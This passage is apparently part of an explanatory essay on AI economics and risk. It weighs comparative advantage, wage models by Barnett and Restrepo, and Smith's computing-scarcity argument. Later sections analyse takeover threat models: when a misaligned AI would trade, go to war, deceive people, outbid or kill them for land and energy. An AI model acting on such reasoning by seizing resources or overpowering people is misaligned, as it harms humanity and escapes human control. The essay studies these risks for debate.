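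The robot is better at both tasks, but each meal it makes costs the AI a shirt that it could have made instead. A meal costs the person only a quarter of a shirt. So the person should make nothing but meals, while the robot spends 2.4 hours on meals and 5.6 hours on shirts. If the person then sells the AI 16 meals for half a shirt each, both end up with as many meals as before and more shirts:

| | Without trade | With trade |
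|---|---|---|
| Person | 16 meals, 4 shirts | 16 meals, 8 shirts |
| AI | 40 meals, 40 shirts | 40 meals, 48 shirts |

The AI would never trade more than one shirt for a meal, because its robot could make the meal in the time it takes to make one shirt. Making a meal means giving up a shirt only because the robot works eight hours a day.

Suppose the AI can add as many robots as it likes at $1 for the equivalent of an hour of human work. It can do more of one task without taking robots off another, so it won't pay a person more than $1 for an hour of the same work, and neither will anyone else. If food and shelter cost $20 a day, a person who works twelve hours earns at most $12, which isn't enough to live on.

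Comparative advantage still holds in this case, since the person is better off with $12 than with nothing. But it implies only that both sides gain from trade, and someone can gain from trade and still earn less than they need to survive. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle also doesn't predict how many jobs there will be or who will get most of the gains.

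Without AI, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers would starve, labour would become scarce, and wages would rise again. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett points out that AI removes this floor. If AIs can do all the work, wages can fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be far less than the cost of feeding a person.

Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

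output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AIs that do the same work as people), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. Suppose the exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Change | Effect on wages |
|---|---|
| Ten times the labour | −60% |
| Ten times the labour and capital | −21% |
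| Ten times the labour and capital, and technology twice as good | +59% |

Barnett therefore thinks that better technology could keep wages up for years, but not forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In early 2025 he guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below the subsistence cost within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. The ultimate limits of technology can hardly matter in the next 20 years, so the 20-year guess depends mainly on whether AIs multiply much faster than factories and roads.

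### Could a shortage of computing power protect wages?

The $1 wage follows only if anyone can add machines freely. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted 2026) that a shortage of computing power could prevent this. Even if AI is better than people at everything, computing power will always be limited, and people don't need any to do their work.

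In Smith's example, the same computing power can produce $1,000 an hour as a doctor or $2,000 an hour as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 an hour. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the patients to the human, even though the AI is five times as productive a doctor.

Critics reply that computing power will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that a richer society will also find more valuable uses for it, so using it for anything else will always mean giving up a lot. This argument works only if valuable new uses appear at least as fast as new computing power, because a human doctor's job depends on AI's least valuable use rather than its best one. Once there is enough computing power for all the $2,000 engineering work, the next unit goes to medicine, and the human doctor has to compete with it.

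*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world with strong AI. Hiring people also has costs besides wages. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* gives the example of a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. Most parents would refuse even if the toddler worked for free.

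Smith says the greatest danger to his argument is that people and AI both need energy and land, even though people don't need computing power. If AI's owners can turn energy into more computing power, they may bid up the price of energy until other people can't afford food. He doubts this will happen soon, because chip factories are so expensive and hard to build that energy isn't the main limit on computing power. He also expects governments to step in, and in 2026 he wrote that his post could be read as a case for restricting data centres.

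Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone. Earth receives about 0.00000005% of the Sun's light. For a superintelligence that could collect all of that light, leaving Earth its share would be like Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, giving away $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

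People could earn their sunlight by working only if they produced more with it than the superintelligence could, by the superintelligence's own standards. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they did. He adds that the usual examples of comparative advantage assume that both sides continue to exist whether or not they trade. Horses could still pull carts, but they cost money to feed, so their owners could save money by getting rid of them.

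Smith and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about what will be scarce. If chips are the main limit, people can keep well-paid jobs that aren't worth using chips on. But if the limit is energy and land, people take up resources that AI could use, even when they work for low wages. Both could be right about different periods, since chip factories are hard to build now but a superintelligence might eventually build them easily.

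### An economy that wouldn't miss its workers

The most careful model of this question is in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo. Its two main assumptions are that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, if it has enough computing power, and that total computing power keeps growing without limit.

He calls work such as producing food and energy "bottleneck" work, because it has to grow if the economy is to keep growing. The economy can keep growing without more "supplementary" work, which perhaps includes live entertainment, crafts and academic economics. He proves that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. If cooking were left entirely to people, for example, the number of meals would stay the same while everything else grew, and the shortage of food would hold the economy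 back. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because using AI for it would waste computing power.

Wages don't fall to zero in this model. People who compete with AI earn the value of the computing power they save. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $50 worth of goods, the nurse earns $50 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. People in jobs that aren't automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise AI would be used for those jobs too.

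Labour's share of all income still shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. If replacing each of eight billion people took 10¹⁷, replacing all human work would take about 8 × 10²⁶. By the time computers could do a thousand times that much, workers would receive at most 0.1% of income. Restrepo's figures imply that computing power has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace computers would reach this level in a little over 50 years. If AI could do the work with less computing power than a brain uses, workers' share would fall that low sooner.

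Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, and would do so if they could earn more there than in the AI economy. But he notes that this proof fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. Even then, he argues, wages and rents together would rise, and people own the land as well as their labour. Workers who own no land might still lose, and nobody would gain from owning land that an AI could take.

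Two later papers question whether AI would take over all the bottleneck work so smoothly. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if physical work needs far more computing power than mental work, people could keep some essential physical jobs, and a meaningful share of income, for a long time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real bottleneck is people's ability to check what AI produces, because unchecked AI work can look useful while doing damage. The need for checking might keep human inspectors employed in an economy that serves people, but a misaligned AI would have no reason to employ them.

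### Why an AI might prefer trade to war

All these models assume that people own themselves and can refuse a bad deal. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that the real reason comparative advantage couldn't protect horses is that this assumption didn't hold for them, since they never agreed to work for anyone. Its example is a dictator of England who conquers Portugal instead of trading with it. He would still want the Portuguese to do whatever they do best, but he would decide whether they benefited.

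Barnett thinks that AIs would usually have good reasons to trade. He argued this in an online discussion of a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, which Leong (2024) had shared as *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. War destroys things and might fail, so two sides that can negotiate usually do better with a deal. Barnett stresses that this holds even if one side is much stronger and neither cares about the other. Large countries rarely conquer small ones, and he thinks the destruction and risk of war explain this better than kindness does.

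A simple bargaining model shows how much this could protect people. Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing 100 units of resources. If the AI fights, it wins everything with probability p and uses up c units. It can therefore expect 100p − c from a war and will accept any deal that gives it more. This leaves people with at most 100(1 − p) + c.

| AI's chance of winning | What fighting costs the AI | Most that people can keep |
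|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 60 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Barnett is right that a deal is always possible in this model, but people's share depends on their ability to resist. *AGI & War* argues that most of what an economy produces today comes from people's work, so killing them would destroy most of what a conqueror wants. That would stop being true once machines did the work.

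A small share of the economy could still be a lot. If the economy had grown 10,000-fold, 0.1% of it would be ten times as much as people have now. But that would help little if the scarce resource were farmland, since nobody can make 10,000 times as much of it.

The two sides may also fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. In the same discussion, the writer Wei Dai gave the example of an AI that thinks it has a 99% chance of winning while people think they have a 50% chance. Before counting the damage from fighting, the AI expects to get 99 of the 100 units and people expect to get 50. No division can satisfy both unless that damage adds up to at least 49 units across the two sides. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that such misjudgements are especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and its reasoning is hard to interpret.

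Some writers think the law could make peace between humans and AIs more attractive. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the two are now in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first. They propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. They argue that this would allow many small trades over a long time, giving both sides more to gain from peace than from war. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) adds that an AI with legal ways to pursue its goals would have less reason to deceive people.

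AIs might also respect human property to protect their own. *The case for AI property rights* compares this to Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth. The other 49 states could easily win a war against Alaska, but they don't seize its wealth, partly because each of them would then fear being next. Similarly, if a group of AIs robbed people, each AI would wonder whether it could trust the rest.

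But the strong don't always treat outsiders by the rules they follow among themselves. Yudkowsky mentions the Europeans who took Native Americans' land. They had elaborate laws to protect each other's property. AIs could likewise agree that only AIs have property rights. The argument from Alaska works best if AIs can't easily tell who would lose their property next, or if some AIs depend on people and would defend them.

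### Other reasons to keep people

A misaligned AI might keep some people as insurance. A solar storm or a fault in all its chips could stop all its machines at once, and people, who live on food and heal by themselves, might be able to restart them. A reader commenting on Smith's post makes a similar case for keeping human scientists, who could catch errors that AIs have in common. But a few thousand people might be enough for these purposes, and an AI could build a backup from different hardware instead. People might also decide not to restart a misaligned AI.

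An AI might also keep people out of curiosity. They are the only species known to have built a technological civilisation, and studying them could help it understand its own origins or predict what aliens would be like. This wouldn't protect very many people either, and those kept for study might not have good lives.

A superintelligence would need to care about people only very slightly to keep them alive. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion people, at 100 watts each, need 800 gigawatts to keep their bodies running, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that spent a billionth of its resources on people could leave Earth all of its sunlight and still have more than half of that billionth left. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* criticises Yudkowsky for not answering the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who think a superintelligence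 might well care about people a little.

Yudkowsky's essay explains why a superintelligence wouldn't keep people just because doing so took few resources. Arnault could give $77 to only about two billion causes before his money ran out, and there are far more possible causes than that. To keep people, a superintelligence would have to care about them in particular. It might, because it learned from human writing and from people's reactions to its answers. But it might instead care about something slightly different, such as people's approval, which it could perhaps get from simulated people using fewer resources. Nobody knows how to check which of these a future AI would want.

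People could also make a deal while the AI still needs them, such as keeping its power stations running in return for a permanent share of the wealth it creates later. But the AI would have to keep its promise after people could no longer punish it for cheating. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* calls this a commitment problem and argues that rapid jumps in AI's abilities would make it worse. The promise would be more credible if other powerful AIs enforced it, or if the AI had a reputation to protect among them.

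### Unemployed, powerless, displaced or dead

Hinton's "after that, maybe not" could mean that people lose their jobs, their power, the resources they live on or their lives. An argument that one of these would happen is often only weak evidence for the others.

If robots become cheap enough, people could lose their jobs even if every AI is harmless. The wage arguments from Barnett and Restrepo support this, but they don't show that people would be poor. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off through other income, such as investment returns. The three work for a company that sells automation, so they have an interest in this being true. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Anton Korinek suggests giving displaced workers a small part of the growing output. If output grew tenfold, a tenth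 of it would equal everything the economy produces today.

People who live on such payments may have little power over whoever makes them. The bargaining model supports this concern, and Kulveit and colleagues similarly worry that governments will neglect citizens whose work they don't need. Barnett distinguishes two versions of this outcome. In one, people receive less than 1% of the world's income but live well, which he considers acceptable and more or less the default. In the other, they are permanently poor and oppressed. But the first could turn into the second, and people without power couldn't prevent it.

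People could also lose their land and energy legally if AI-run businesses outbid them, as in the harsher outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe. Smith compares this to a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, which growing crops for export is thought to have worsened. Giving AIs property rights might prevent a war but make people more likely to be outbid, since AIs could then bid for land on their own behalf.

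An AI would kill people only if it wanted something they were using or feared what they might do, could defeat them without losing much, and cared too little to spare them; their low wages would not give it a reason. Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight supports the conclusion that an AI would kill people if those conditions hold. The horse is a weaker parallel, because farmers could reduce the number of horses by breeding fewer. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so an AI that wanted their land quickly would have to attack them, as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*.
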